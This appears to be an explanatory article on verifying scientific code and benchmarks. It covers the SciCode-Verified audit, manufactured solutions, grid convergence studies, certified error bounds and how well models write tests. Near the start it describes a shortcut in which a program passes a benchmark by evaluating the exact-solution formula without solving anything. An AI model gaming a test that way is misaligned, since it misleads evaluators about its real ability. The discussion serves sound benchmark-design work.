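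The relative L2 error can hide a large error at a single grid point, and it does not measure what happens between the points. In one of the benchmark's example problems, the current is so strong that a solution could change sharply within about 0.00001 of a wall, while the grid points are 0.02 apart.

A program can also violate a conservation law and still have a small error. For example, a program simulating a sealed tank of salt water might be exact except that it loses 0.2% of the salt during the test, evenly throughout the tank. Its relative L2 error would be 0.002, which passes a limit of 0.0023. A second program with errors of the same size, too high in some places and too low in others, could lose no salt overall and get the same score. In a simulation 500 times as long as the test, the first program would retain only 37% of the salt if the loss continued at the same rate. Comparing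 the total salt at the start and end would reveal the loss.

Sometimes the graded quantity leaves out part of the answer. For the deformed quarter disc, the program has to report how far each point moves but not in which direction, so a program that moved every point the opposite way would have the same error.

A program could also take the shortcut that Linghu and Wang found and return the exact solution without solving anything. The benchmark withholds that solution, but for all four problems in the first table it gives the boundary values as a formula that also holds everywhere inside the region. For the substance in a current, the formula is sin(2πx) sin(2πy). A program that evaluated it at all 10,000 grid points would have almost no error, finish in a fraction of a second, and pass all three stages. Giving the boundary values as a list of numbers would make this shortcut much harder.

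## Faulty reference answers and the audit of SciCode

Grading a program by its error works only if the reference answer is right and every correct program returns a result close to it. Most problems in SciCode, a widely used benchmark of research code, failed at least one of these conditions. An audit in August 2026 concluded that leading models could solve far more of the problems than their scores showed.

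### How SciCode marks a program

*SciCode* (Tian, Gao et al., 2024) contains 80 research problems from 16 fields, including quantum chemistry, optics and ecology. Scientists wrote the problems, mostly from scripts they used in their own work. Each problem is a sequence of subproblems, 338 in all. The model writes one Python function per subproblem, and later functions can call earlier ones. One problem simulates a magnet as a grid of atoms that each point up or down. The first step finds an atom's four neighbours, and the last estimates the temperature at which the magnet loses its magnetism.

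Most tests compare a function's output with a stored answer, usually using NumPy's `allclose`. Others check a result known from theory or a published paper, such as the magnet's critical temperature, which should be about 2.269 in suitable units. A model solves a problem only if it passes every subproblem, so a model with a 60% chance of passing each of four independent subproblems would solve only about 13% of such problems.

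Every problem went through three rounds of checking. At least two scientists from its field reviewed it, and one from another field looked for missing information. GPT-4 then attempted it, and the scientists studied its programs and changed the tests where necessary to stop wrong programs from passing.

The first scores were low. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model that Tian and colleagues tested, solved 26.0% of the subproblems and 4.6% of the whole problems. With the scientists' background text, which explains the theory behind each step, it solved 35.4% and 12.3%. Systems built on 2025 models did little better on whole problems. The best of the 33 results on the *SciCode* page of HAL, a Princeton leaderboard for AI agents, is 9.23%, or six of 65 problems.

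### A shared ceiling

Epoch AI publishes SciCode scores, which the testing company Artificial Analysis measures as the share of subproblems a model passes. By July 2026, these scores had almost stopped rising. Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3 scored 59%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56%, the same as its predecessor GPT-5.5. Either research code was still too hard for all of these models, or something was wrong with the benchmark.

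In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) audited the 65 problems that SciCode uses for testing and found 263 defects. One problem, about focusing a laser beam, had no unique answer, so they dropped it. That left 64 problems with 287 subproblems and 262 defects. They judged that 192 of these defects could make SciCode reject a correct program that followed the instructions. Another 62 did not affect the scores, and the remaining 8 made tests too lenient.

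The 192 defects affected 155 subproblems and 58 of the 64 problems. All models faced the same defects, which would explain why their scores were so close. The 132 unaffected subproblems are 46% of the total, and the models that Hu and colleagues ran on the original benchmark scored 45% to 60%. But a defect didn't always cause a failure. Kimi K3 passed 173 subproblems, so at least 41 of its passes were on affected ones.

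| Kind of defect | Number |
|---|---|
| Unstated convention | 77 |
| Wrong stored answer, formula or label | 33 |
| Dependence on a random-number sequence | 22 |
| Test that can't tell right from wrong | 14 |
| Tolerance too tight | 13 |
| Instructions that contradict the stored answer | 9 |
| Stored answer that can't be reproduced | 9 |
| Slips in the text or code | 85 |

Finding the slips took no special knowledge, but finding the other 177 defects required knowledge of physics or mathematics. That may explain why so many remained after three rounds of checking.

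### Two right answers, one stored

Problem 74 asks for a QR factorization, which writes a matrix as a product of two others. The columns of Q are perpendicular and have length 1, and R has only zeros below its diagonal. The Householder method finds them using reflections, each of which clears one column of R below the diagonal. For the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (4, 3), one reflection gives

Q = (−0.6, −0.8), (−0.8, 0.6)
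R = (−5, −3), (0, 1)

The last column has nothing below the diagonal to clear, so a program can stop here. If it applies a final reflection anyway, the last column of Q and the last entry of R change sign:

Q = (−0.6, 0.8), (−0.8, −0.6)
R = (−5, −3), (0, −1)

SciCode's prompt didn't say whether to include the final reflection in the QR factorization, but its stored answer included it. Multiplying Q by R gives the original matrix either way. The last entry of the stored R was −1.498, so a program that returned 1.498 failed with a relative error of 200% in that entry, although its factorization was correct.

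Hu and colleagues added the missing instruction to the prompt. For some other problems, they instead changed the test to check a property that every correct answer must have. That would have worked here too, since a test can multiply Q by R and check the shape of both.

Accurate programs can fail because of an unstated convention. In problem 57, a program finds the energy levels of a vibrating particle by trying energies at regular intervals. The lowest level is exactly 1 in the problem's units, but the stored answer was about 1.0289, the first trial energy above it. A program that refined its estimate to 1.0000 therefore failed.

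### Stored answers that were wrong

Problem 22 concerns a table of coefficients describing how a wave's pattern changes when the coordinates rotate. A rotation can't change the overall strength of the wave, so the table has to preserve lengths. The formula in the background text had −2 instead of +2, and the resulting table violated this property by 0.3 to 0.6. The stored answers came from the same formula, so the tests rejected programs with the correct sign. With the sign corrected, the formula gives the right coefficients to 14 decimal places.

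Some defects in this category were in the prompt rather than the stored answer. In problem 58, on the structure of dense stars, the prompt had r³ instead of r² in the equation for the star's mass, but the reference program used r². A model that used the correct equation instead of the one in the prompt could have passed. Other prompts had lost part of a physical constant, such as the 1.6 in the charge of the electron, which any current model can supply. All 192 defects could mislead a model that followed the instructions, but some would not have prevented a model that corrected the mistake from passing.

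Stored answers can also go out of date. For five subproblems, the unchanged reference code gave different values when Hu and colleagues ran it with current software. They updated the stored answers but did not count these cases as defects. All four models with a detailed before-and-after comparison went from failing to passing on four of the five subproblems.

### Random numbers and impossible tolerances

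In problem 68, a program estimates the lowest energy of a helium atom by moving many simulated particles at random. The original test started the random-number generator from a fixed seed and compared the whole sequence of energies with a stored one. A correct program that drew its random numbers in a different order produced different energies and failed. The corrected test requires the average energy to be within 0.05 of the known value, −2.9037 hartrees (the atomic unit of energy).

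Problem 67 has a tolerance that ordinary 64-bit arithmetic cannot be expected to meet. Its test compares a calculation for 101 layers of electrons with an exact formula and allows a relative difference of 10⁻¹⁵. That is only about five times the gap between neighbouring 64-bit numbers just above 1, which is about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. If each layer adds a rounding error of one gap, the total error is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or 20 times the tolerance. Hu and colleagues raised the tolerance to 10⁻⁸.

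### A test too symmetric to be useful

Problem 5 uses the Lanczos method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix and turns the results into a set of perpendicular vectors. SciCode's test required six of them, but its matrix and starting vector were both symmetric. The same difficulty arises in a smaller example, where the matrix has rows (2, 1, 0), (1, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 2) and the starting vector is (1, 1, 1). Multiplying once gives (3, 4, 3), and multiplying again gives (10, 14, 10).

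Each vector reads the same backwards, so only two of its three numbers can vary independently. At most two such vectors can be perpendicular to each other, and a third would have to be zero. In SciCode's test, the limit was four. When a program computes the fifth vector, only rounding error is left, which it then scales up to length 1. Two correct programs may therefore give different answers, and Hu and colleagues warn that a flawed program can pass the test. They replaced the starting vector with an asymmetric one so that all six steps run properly.

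### Twelve models on the corrected benchmark

Hu and colleagues ran twelve models on both versions of the benchmark, with the background text included. Subproblem scores rose from 45–60% to 84–98%, and whole-problem scores from 9–27% to 69–92%. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Subproblems, original | Subproblems, corrected | Whole problems, original | Whole problems, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
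| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2% | 98.3% | 23.4% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.7% | 95.1% | 20.3% | 90.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.5% | 97.2% | 17.2% | 87.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.2% | 89.5% | 23.4% | 81.2% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 51.9% | 89.9% | 26.6% | 79.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.0% | 92.3% | 25.0% | 78.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 60.3% | 89.2% | 21.9% | 76.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 45.3% | 83.7% | 9.4% | 68.8% |

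Comparing code's output with a reference answer can therefore understate a model's ability at least as much as weak tests overstate it. EvalPlus's additional tests lowered GPT-4's HumanEval score by 12 points, while correcting SciCode raised every model's subproblem score by 29 to 40 points. Kimi K3 had the highest subproblem score of the twelve models on the original benchmark but came tenth on the corrected one.

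The models did worse without the background text, a setting closer to how a researcher would use them. In that setting, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80% to 83% of the subproblems and 52% to 66% of the whole problems. Two DeepSeek models solved 63% and 68% of the subproblems.

Some of these failures were real scientific mistakes. In problem 54, the prompt specified an unusual form of the equations for a substance carried along by a flow, and all three stronger models replaced it with the textbook form. In problem 69, light bounces straight back from a material and transfers twice its momentum, but the models left out the factor of two.

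### Fairer marking or easier problems?

The corrected prompts contain more information than the originals, so some of the gain may have come from making the problems easier. Hu and colleagues deny this, arguing that they added only what a well-posed problem needs. To measure how much of the gain came from the corrected tests alone, they also ran those tests on the programs that models had written for the original prompts. GPT-5.5's total rose from 160 subproblems to 200, and it reached 273 when the model wrote new programs for the corrected prompts. The corrected tests alone therefore account for 40 of the 113 extra passes, or 35%. For the other three models in this comparison, they account for 20% to 27%.

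These percentages probably understate how unfair the original benchmark was. An old program that left out the final reflection in problem 74, which the original prompt never mentioned, would still fail. In 16 subproblems, the corrections also changed what the function takes in or returns, so some old programs failed only because they no longer fitted the test.

The rest of the gain combines the effects of clearer conventions, any extra help in the prompts, and chance differences between runs. Hu and colleagues did not run the experiments needed to separate these effects.

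Some additions leave the difficulty unchanged. Telling a model to use base-2 logarithms for an entropy doesn't help it work out the entropy. Other additions solve part of the problem for the model. In problem 55, a program has to detect stripes in a simulated pattern by looking for a peak in its spectrum. The original prompt left the method open, while the corrected one specifies how to group the data, which library function to call and how close the peak must be to its expected position. The physics is the same, but a researcher would normally have to make those choices.

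Most of the scores come from single runs, and each of the 64 problems is worth 1.6 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. But chance could hardly explain gains of 29 points or more for all twelve models.

A more serious limitation is that all the reviewers were authors of the audit. One expert examined each problem, and a second tried to refute every proposed correction. The second expert did not search for defects independently, so the audit did not measure how often two experts would agree.

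### Would the audit have found false acceptances?

The audit counted 8 lenient tests and 192 defects in the other direction, but its own log shows that more than 8 tests could pass wrong programs. In problem 21, two of the three expected answers were zero and the third was about 10⁻²⁷, so a program that always returned zero passed. In problem 16, a program could pass by sorting the numbers on a matrix's diagonal instead of running the required method. The log lists both defects as too strict or wrong, not as too lenient.

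Wrong stored answers can also cause both false rejections and false acceptances. The answers for problem 22 rejected programs with the correct sign and favoured programs that copied the incorrect formula from the background text. The audit counts this defect only as a false rejection.

The audit was probably more likely to find false rejections than false acceptances. Hu and colleagues ran each reference program against its own tests and say they looked for wrong or irreproducible answers, tight tolerances, dependence on random numbers, unstated conventions and faulty prompts, all of which can make a correct program fail. To find false acceptances, a reviewer needs to run wrong programs, such as those Du and colleagues made by planting thousands of faults in GPU code. Hu and colleagues tried wrong programs for some problems. In problem 22, for example, they added tests that catch all six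 wrong versions they knew of. But they don't report doing this systematically.

Even so, SciCode may really have had few lenient tests, since the round of checking with GPT-4 was partly meant to remove them. But those that remained could be very weak. In problem 66, the test was supposed to accept an energy within 2 units of the reference. Because of a misplaced bracket, it checked only that the energy was not too high, so an answer a million units too low would have passed.

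Hu and colleagues say that no corrected problem accepts a wrong answer, but the new helium test casts doubt on this. The Hartree–Fock method, a standard approximation that includes only the average effect of each electron on the other, gives helium an energy of −2.8617 hartrees. That is off by 0.042, so it would pass the new limit of 0.05, even though the method in problem 68 is meant to capture the effect that Hartree–Fock leaves out. Hu and colleagues report that correct programs came within about 0.01, so they could have set a stricter limit. The corrected scores are much closer to the models' real ability than the original ones, but may be somewhat too high.

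### Scientific tests in two other benchmarks

*AInsteinBench* (Duston, Xin and colleagues, 2025) takes most of its 244 tasks from real changes to six scientific software packages. For these tasks, the tests had to fail on the old code and pass on the developers' corrected version, so each set of tests rejects at least one program known to be wrong. Experts then added test cases where a wrong program could have passed, and removed requirements that would reject a valid alternative, such as a needless limit on the number of iterations.

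One task shows how to test code without a stored answer. The molecular simulator OpenMM splits the calculation of electric forces into two parts, and a setting called alpha determines how. The total energy shouldn't depend on alpha, but for a single charged particle, changing alpha from 3 to 4 changed the energy by about 1.3 kilojoules per mole. A model found that a term was missing and added it, which cut the difference to about 0.001. Refining the grid and tightening the error settings reduced it to 0.00002, which indicated that the remainder was numerical error. OpenMM's original tests had not checked this property for such systems.

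The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 44.0% of the tasks. Duston and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are still "imperfect scientific oracles" and can pass incorrect code or fail correct code.

*MMSciCode* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 624 functions from the published code of 285 research papers. The model receives excerpts from the paper and has to rewrite a missing function. Experts wrote an average of 7.2 tests per function, including edge cases, and confirmed that the original code passed them all. Two experts reviewed every problem, and 54 of the 658 candidates needed changes or removal. In SciCode, 58 of 64 problems had defects that lowered scores. These figures come from different kinds of review, so the much smaller share in MMSciCode doesn't show that it has fewer defects.

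Requiring the original code to pass catches tests that are simply broken, but it can't reveal a mistake in that code or a test that depends on an arbitrary choice the paper never mentions. GPT-5.4 solved 59.9% of the problems in a single attempt, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, which could run and revise its programs, solved 88.8%. Human specialists solved 26 of a sample of 30 using textbooks and online material, and 28 after correcting their remaining errors with the reference solutions in front of them. Xia and colleagues treat this as roughly the upper limit of human performance, but faulty tests could also explain the last two failures.

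## Convergence tests, manufactured solutions and error bounds

Refining the grid helped show that the last discrepancy in the OpenMM task was only numerical error. In a stricter version of this check, numerical analysts measure how fast the error shrinks and compare that with the rate theory predicts for the method. A program can fail this check even when its answers look accurate, and it works for equations that nobody can solve exactly.

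### How fast the error should fall

Once the steps are small enough, the error of most numerical methods follows

E(h) ≈ C × hᵖ

where h is the step size or grid spacing, C is a constant and p is the order of accuracy. Halving h divides the error by 2ᵖ, so two runs are enough to measure p:

p = log(E(h) / E(h/2)) / log 2

Suppose a program is off by 0.004 with one step size and by 0.001 with half that step. The ratio is 4, so p = log 4 / log 2 = 2. If the second error is 0.002 instead, the ratio is 2 and p = 1. For a second-order method this points to a fault, even though both runs would pass a test with a tolerance of 0.01. In the coffee program, halving Euler's one-minute step cuts the error from 1.34 degrees to 0.66, so p is about 1, as it should be for Euler's method.

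In *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, Roy (2004) ranks four checks from least to most demanding. In the first, an expert judges whether the output seems right. In the second, which ODE-1000 uses, a tester measures the error against a known answer and decides whether it is small enough. The third check is whether the error shrinks on finer grids, and the fourth is whether it shrinks at the expected rate.

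The measured p can be wrong if the steps are so large that the formula doesn't hold, or so small that rounding error dominates. Stopping the iteration too early can also distort p. Roy recommends keeping rounding and iteration errors at least 100 times smaller than the discretization error. Roache (2019), in *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification*, warns that the default stopping rules in commercial fluid-flow programs are often far too loose.

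### Choosing the answer first

Measuring the error requires an exact solution. Testers traditionally used problems simple enough to solve by hand, but these can leave part of the program untested. Roy gives the example of flow between two parallel plates, one of which is moving. The fluid's speed increases linearly from the fixed plate to the moving one. The viscosity term contains the second derivative of the speed, which is zero here, so a program with the wrong viscosity can still get the right answer.

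The method of manufactured solutions avoids this by starting from the answer. The tester picks a formula, works out which problem it solves, and gives the program that problem. Take the equation for heat spreading along a rod one metre long:

∂u/∂t = 0.1 ∂²u/∂x²

where u is the temperature. Choose the solution

u = eᵗ sin(πx)

This rod stays at zero at both ends while its middle grows hotter without limit. No real rod would do that, but the test concerns only the mathematics. The two sides of the equation become

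∂u/∂t = eᵗ sin(πx)

0.1 ∂²u/∂x² = −0.1π² eᵗ sin(πx)

They don't match, so the chosen formula doesn't solve the original equation. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the heat source that makes up the difference:

Q = (1 + 0.1π²) eᵗ sin(πx)

The chosen formula is therefore the exact solution of

∂u/∂t = 0.1 ∂²u/∂x² + Q

It also gives starting temperatures of sin(πx) and a temperature of zero at both ends. At t = 1, the temperature at the middle of the rod should be e, or about 2.718.

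Suppose the program uses the simplest explicit method, with points Δx apart and time steps of Δt:

new uᵢ = uᵢ + Δt × [0.1 (uᵢ₊₁ − 2uᵢ + uᵢ₋₁) / Δx² + Qᵢ]

Roy derives the order of this method by expanding the neighbouring values as Taylor series. The error from the time step is proportional to Δt, and the error from the spacing is proportional to Δx². If each refinement halves Δx and quarters Δt, both errors should fall by a factor of four, so p should be 2 when measured against Δx.

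The next table gives the error in the middle of the rod at t = 1 for a correct program and three faulty ones. The first faulty program calculates Δx by dividing the rod's length by the number of points instead of the number of intervals, so it uses 1/11 instead of 1/10 on the coarsest grid. The second uses a diffusivity of 0.11 instead of 0.1. The third takes Q from the end of each time step instead of the start.

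| Intervals | Time step | Correct | Wrong spacing | Wrong diffusivity | Late source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.0143 | 0.239 | 0.125 | 0.0810 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.0035 | 0.118 | 0.116 | 0.0200 |
| 40 | 0.0025 | 0.0009 | 0.059 | 0.113 | 0.0050 |
| p, from the last two grids | | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The program with the wrong spacing approaches the right answer, but too slowly. With 1,000 intervals its error would be less than 0.1%, so it would pass a test with a 1% limit, but the fault can be detected from its order of convergence. With the wrong diffusivity, the error levels off at about 0.113 however fine the grid is.

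Researchers have seen both patterns after planting errors in working programs. In *How to train your solver* (2021), which simulates a fluid as moving particles, an error in the formula for the net outflow of fluid reduced the order of convergence to zero. *Manufactured Solutions for the Method-of-Moments Implementation of the Electric-Field Integral Equation* (2020) describes four errors planted in an electromagnetics program. With one of them, the program still converged, but only at first order, which is how the researchers detected the error. The test can be almost too sensitive, because according to Roache, a first-order formula at a single boundary point can lower the order of the whole solution while barely changing the size of the error.

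The late source makes the error more than five times as large on every grid, but it goes undetected because the error still falls at the right rate. Krueger, Mousseau and Hassan, in *Local Truncation Error-Informed Code Verification*, point out the general weakness that the method doesn't identify coding errors of the same order as the numerical method itself.

For generated code, it also matters who derives Q. The test exposed the wrong diffusivity only because Q came from the requested equation. If a language model misread the diffusivity as 0.01 instead of 0.1 and used the wrong value both in the program and to derive Q, the program would pass with p = 2. A faulty specification caused the same kind of problem in MooseBench.

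The program must also accept a source term, which code written for one particular request may not do. For complicated equations, testers use algebra software to derive the source term Q and turn it into code, which can introduce errors. Roache describes a study in which the software wrote the constants in Q with only single precision, which corrupted the first round of tests.

Some work on language models already uses manufactured solutions. PDEAgent-Bench has one for its problem about a substance in a current, but doesn't measure the order of convergence. Cai and colleagues trained their models on a collection of example solvers covering 71 standard numerical schemes, and checked the collection with manufactured solutions and grid refinement.

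### The blind test at Sandia

In *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, a Sandia report published in 2000, Salari and Knupp tested how well the method finds mistakes in a large program. Salari had written and verified a fluid-flow program with many options. Knupp planted mistakes in it, and Salari tried to find them using manufactured solutions.

Roache reports 21 cases, including one in which Knupp had changed nothing. Salari detected all ten of the coding errors that would have affected accuracy, along with several less serious ones. Several mistakes went undetected because they didn't change the order of convergence, as Roache says one should expect. A few cases involved something other than the solution itself, such as a wrong time step or an error in processing the results afterwards.

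The test misses mistakes that don't affect what it measures. For example, a mistake in an iterative routine may double the number of rounds it takes to reach the same answer, but the errors on each grid stay the same, and so does p. Roache doesn't count this as a failure because the mistake affects only the program's efficiency, though a user who pays for computing time might disagree.

Catching ten errors out of ten doesn't establish a detection rate, because a method that missed one such error in ten would still catch all ten about 35% of the time. A better reason for confidence is that a mistake that lowers the order of convergence must change the measured order, provided the test runs the faulty line and the mistake affects the result for the chosen solution. The test can't detect mistakes in options it never switches on.

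The main objection to manufactured solutions is the work involved. Roache quotes an experienced reviewer, Rider, who considers the source terms difficult to produce and prone to error. Roache accepts this but argues that the work is worthwhile when the solution is used across many programs and options. If a program has 100 combinations of options, one manufactured solution could replace ten simplified textbook problems and cut the number of grid studies from 1,000 to 100. That argument is weaker for a program that a language model writes for a single calculation, because each new program needs its own test. Benchmark designers can avoid the repeated work by writing one manufactured problem and giving it to every model.

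### Estimating the error when the answer is unknown

Even a correct program can give a poor answer on a coarse grid. Roy therefore separates code verification, which looks for mistakes in the program, from solution verification, which estimates the error of a particular run. Solution verification has to be repeated for every substantially different simulation, usually without an exact answer to compare against.

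The standard tool is the grid convergence index, which Roache proposed in the 1990s. It compares the answers from three grids, each twice as fine as the one before. Call them f₃ (coarse), f₂ (medium) and f₁ (fine). If the error is C × hᵖ on the fine grid, it is 2ᵖ times as large on the medium grid, so the difference between the two answers is 2ᵖ − 1 times the fine grid's error. This gives

p = log((f₃ − f₂) / (f₂ − f₁)) / log 2

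estimated error = |f₂ − f₁| / (2ᵖ − 1)

The index multiplies this estimate by a safety factor, usually 1.25 or 3, and expresses the result as a percentage of f₁.

For the coffee, Euler's method with steps of 1, ½ and ¼ minute gives 44.41, 45.09 and 45.43 °C. The differences are 0.687 and 0.332, so p is about 1.05 and the estimated error is 0.31 degrees. With a safety factor of 1.25, the true temperature should lie within 0.39 degrees of 45.43, and the exact value, 45.75, does.

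Choosing the safety factor takes judgement, as a harder example shows. Dovelos (2026), in *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, studied a model of a heart treatment that destroys tissue with electric pulses. The program has to calculate the impedance, or electrical resistance, between a small metal electrode and a grounded box around the tissue and blood. The correct value is 93.9503 ohms. Dovelos used FEniCSx, the finite element package that includes DOLFINx, on a grid like one a typical user would choose, without extra points near the electrode's sharp edges.

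The answers converged smoothly, with an observed order of 1.09. A safety factor of 1.25 put the impedance between 93.5687 and 93.9499 ohms, just missing the true value. A factor of 3 gave a range that contained it. Roache reserves 1.25 for cases where the observed order matches the theoretical one, so a careful user would have chosen 3 here. But that user has to know the theoretical order and decide whether the grids are fine enough for the formula to hold.

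### Wrong programs that converge

A safety factor does not help if the program converges to the wrong answer. Dovelos made five one-line changes to a correct program for the heart problem and ran each version on grids of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 mm. All five would have passed a grid study, but they converged to impedances ranging from 0.393 to 590 ohms. The most misleading version treated the top of the region as insulated instead of grounded and gave 94.16 ohms, about 0.2% from the true value.

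Language models wrote three programs for the same problem from a specification. Claude Opus 5.5's program was 88 lines long and correct, and became the starting point for the five faulty versions. The other two came from separate runs of a small Qwen 3.8 model with 27 billion parameters. One of these crashed on a system of equations with no unique solution, filled its output with "not a number", and returned the exit code for success. An automated pipeline that checked only the exit code would have recorded the run as completed.

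The other Qwen program, at 814 lines, never solved the equation. It set the right voltages on the boundary but didn't carry them into the equations for the interior, so every interior point stayed at zero volts. The whole voltage drop occurred within one grid cell next to the electrode. As the cells became smaller, the calculated impedance changed smoothly, with an apparent order of 1.2, but it was too small by a factor of about 1.5 million.

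A rough estimate of the correct value would have been enough to reject that answer, and Dovelos notes that a manufactured solution would also have shown that the program was wrong. But checking the order of magnitude would have missed four of the five one-line bugs.

### Upper and lower bounds without a reference

Dovelos's remedy is for each program to return a certificate with its answer. A separate checker uses the certificate to calculate lower and upper bounds on the true impedance, without needing the true value.

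A small circuit shows how this is possible. Current passes through a 1-ohm resistor and splits between a 2-ohm and a 6-ohm resistor. The total resistance is 2.5 ohms, but suppose nobody has worked that out.

For the lower bound, put 1 volt across the circuit and guess the voltage at the point where the current splits. The true voltages produce less heat than any other choice with the same voltages at the ends. A guess of 0.5 volts gives

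0.5²/1 + 0.5²/2 + 0.5²/6 = 0.417 watts

The true heat is 1 divided by the resistance, and it can't exceed 0.417, so the resistance is at least 2.4 ohms.

For the upper bound, send 1 amp through the circuit and guess how it splits. The true currents also produce less heat than any others that add up correctly. A guess of 0.7 and 0.3 amps gives

1² × 1 + 0.7² × 2 + 0.3² × 6 = 2.52 watts

At 1 amp, the true heat in watts equals the resistance in ohms, so the resistance is at most 2.52 ohms. Both guesses were wrong, but together they prove that the resistance is between 2.4 and 2.52 ohms. Better guesses would narrow this range.

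The certificate for the heart problem works the same way. It consists of a voltage at every point, with exactly the required values on the electrode and the grounded boundary, and a current that conserves charge exactly. The checker verifies these conditions against a written specification, then calculates the heat from the voltage and from the current, tracking the largest possible rounding error. With a certificate from FEniCSx on a fine grid, the bounds were 93.950274296 and 93.950275789 ohms.

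The programs in this experiment returned only voltages, so Dovelos used a separate program, an adapter, to calculate a suitable current. This takes about as much computation as solving the original problem. The upper bound depends almost entirely on the adapter, so the lower bound is more informative about the program under test. A poor current from the adapter would only widen the bounds, because any current that conserves charge gives a valid upper bound.

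The checker rejects a certificate that violates the specification. It marks a reported impedance as refuted if the value lies outside the bounds, and as unsupported if the value lies inside them but the bounds don't establish it to within 0.1%.

| Program | Reported impedance (ohms) | Bounds (ohms) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top insulated instead of grounded | 94.16 | none | rejected |
| Voltage on only one face of the electrode | 390.9 | none | rejected |
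| Tissue and blood conductivities swapped | 136.7 | 88.62 to 93.98 | refuted |
| Factor for distance from the axis missing | 0.393 | 40.34 to 93.98 | refuted |
| Factor of 2π missing from the current | 590.0 | 93.90 to 93.98 | refuted |
| Qwen program that ran | 0.00006 | 0.00006 to 93.98 | unsupported |
| Claude program | 93.90 | 93.90 to 93.98 | certified |

The bounds are useful even when the program is wrong. The version without the factor of 2π calculated the voltages correctly and went wrong only in the last step, so its certificate still gave the true impedance to within 0.1%. For the insulated top, only the comparison with the specification revealed the fault, so it is essential that the specification is correct. The checker, the adapter and Dovelos's own solver also share the code that identifies boundary points, so an error there could affect all three.

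The experiments cover a single application. The bounds assume a linear, steady problem whose equation describes a state of balance, as in steady heat flow or electrostatics, so they don't apply as they stand to problems such as turbulent flow. Dovelos expects similar bounds for some nonlinear problems, such as tissue whose conductivity rises with the electric field, but the experiments don't include one. Three generated programs are also far too few to estimate how often models write faulty solvers, especially as the two models ran under different conditions.

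None of these checks can tell whether the equation describes the real heart, rod or cup of coffee. They detect different faults in how a program solves the equation it was given:

| Check | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Order of accuracy with a manufactured solution | Mistakes that slow or stop convergence | Mistakes of the same order as the method; faults in code the test doesn't run; too coarse a grid in a later run |
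| Grid convergence index | Too coarse a grid, if the user judges the order and safety factor well | Convergence to the wrong answer |
| Certificate with upper and lower bounds | A wrong or unsupported answer in a particular run | Mistakes in the specification; errors in problems for which no such bounds exist |

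## Tests that language models write for their own code

In the heart-treatment experiment, a separate checker accepted or rejected each program's answer. Someone who asks a coding agent for a simulation usually has no such checker. A coding agent is a language model with tools for running programs, reading the results and revising its code, and it often writes its own tests. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to its agent Claude Code, describes how the agent runs a check, reads the result and "iterates until the check passes". If the check is a faulty test, the agent stops too early or keeps changing code that was already right.

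A test written by an agent is especially likely to miss that agent's own mistakes. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that fails only on an empty list. An agent that overlooks this case repairs the program for ordinary lists, writes a test with an ordinary list, sees it pass and stops. Asking for more tests may not help, because the agent can overlook the empty list in those too.

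Agents differ greatly in how often they write tests. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports on six models tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 faults in real Python software. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the tasks and MiniMax M2 for 98.6%, yet GPT-5.2 solved more tasks. Telling four models to write more or fewer test files made no statistically significant difference to how many tasks they solved.

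One reason may be that the files did little testing. They contained more print statements than checks. More than half of the checks required exact equality, which suits much ordinary software but few numerical results. Fewer than a tenth accepted a range or a nearby value, or looked for an expected error message.

### How to score a test

*FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models write tests for numerical code. The benchmark, which first appeared in December 2025, has 33 tasks from a first graduate course on finite elements and related methods. For each task, a model writes a program and, separately, tests for such a program. A test succeeds only if it accepts a correct program and rejects every faulty program assigned to it, so a test that always passes or always fails does not succeed. This method resembles mutation analysis, but the researchers wrote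 the faulty programs by hand and assigned only a few to each test.

One of the simpler tasks is to calculate the stiffness matrix of a beam, a table of 144 numbers that relates the forces at the beam's two ends to the movements of those ends. A beam, like a ruler, can be easier to bend in one direction than in another, so the program needs two bending constants, I_y and I_z. One of the faulty programs swaps them.

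Some reasonable tests would miss the swap. The matrix should be symmetric, and moving the whole beam without deforming it should take no force, but both remain true when the constants are swapped. Comparing the numbers with the correct values for a square beam would also miss it, because a square beam's two constants are equal.

The benchmark's own test clamps one end of the beam, pushes on the other with a force F, and compares the movement with a textbook formula:

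movement = F L³ / (3 E I)

Here L is the beam's length, E is the stiffness of its material, and I is the bending constant for the direction of the push. With the test's values, the end should move 0.032 millimetres when pushed in one direction. The swapped program gives 0.021 millimetres, so it fails the test.

GPT-5 was the best test writer among the ten models in the original study, with 73.8% of its tests succeeding on average. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were close behind, at about 72%. But no model wrote a successful test for the three tasks that require calculating the load at which a frame buckles. Inability to do the calculation doesn't fully explain this, because GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each wrote a correct program in all five attempts at the easiest version, which supplies all the component functions.

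In the hardest version, the faulty programs just return zeros or ones. Almost any sensible test would reject them, so most of the failed tests probably also rejected the correct program.

### Good programmers and good testers

In November 2026, Hamdi and colleagues extended FEM-Bench with 17 harder tasks, on topics such as metals that deform permanently, rubber-like materials and vibrating solids. They gave each task to 15 models five times, so each model wrote 85 programs and 85 sets of tests. In this part of the study, the models couldn't run their programs or tests before submitting them. The table shows nine of the models.

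| Model | Correct programs | Successful tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% | 53.2% |
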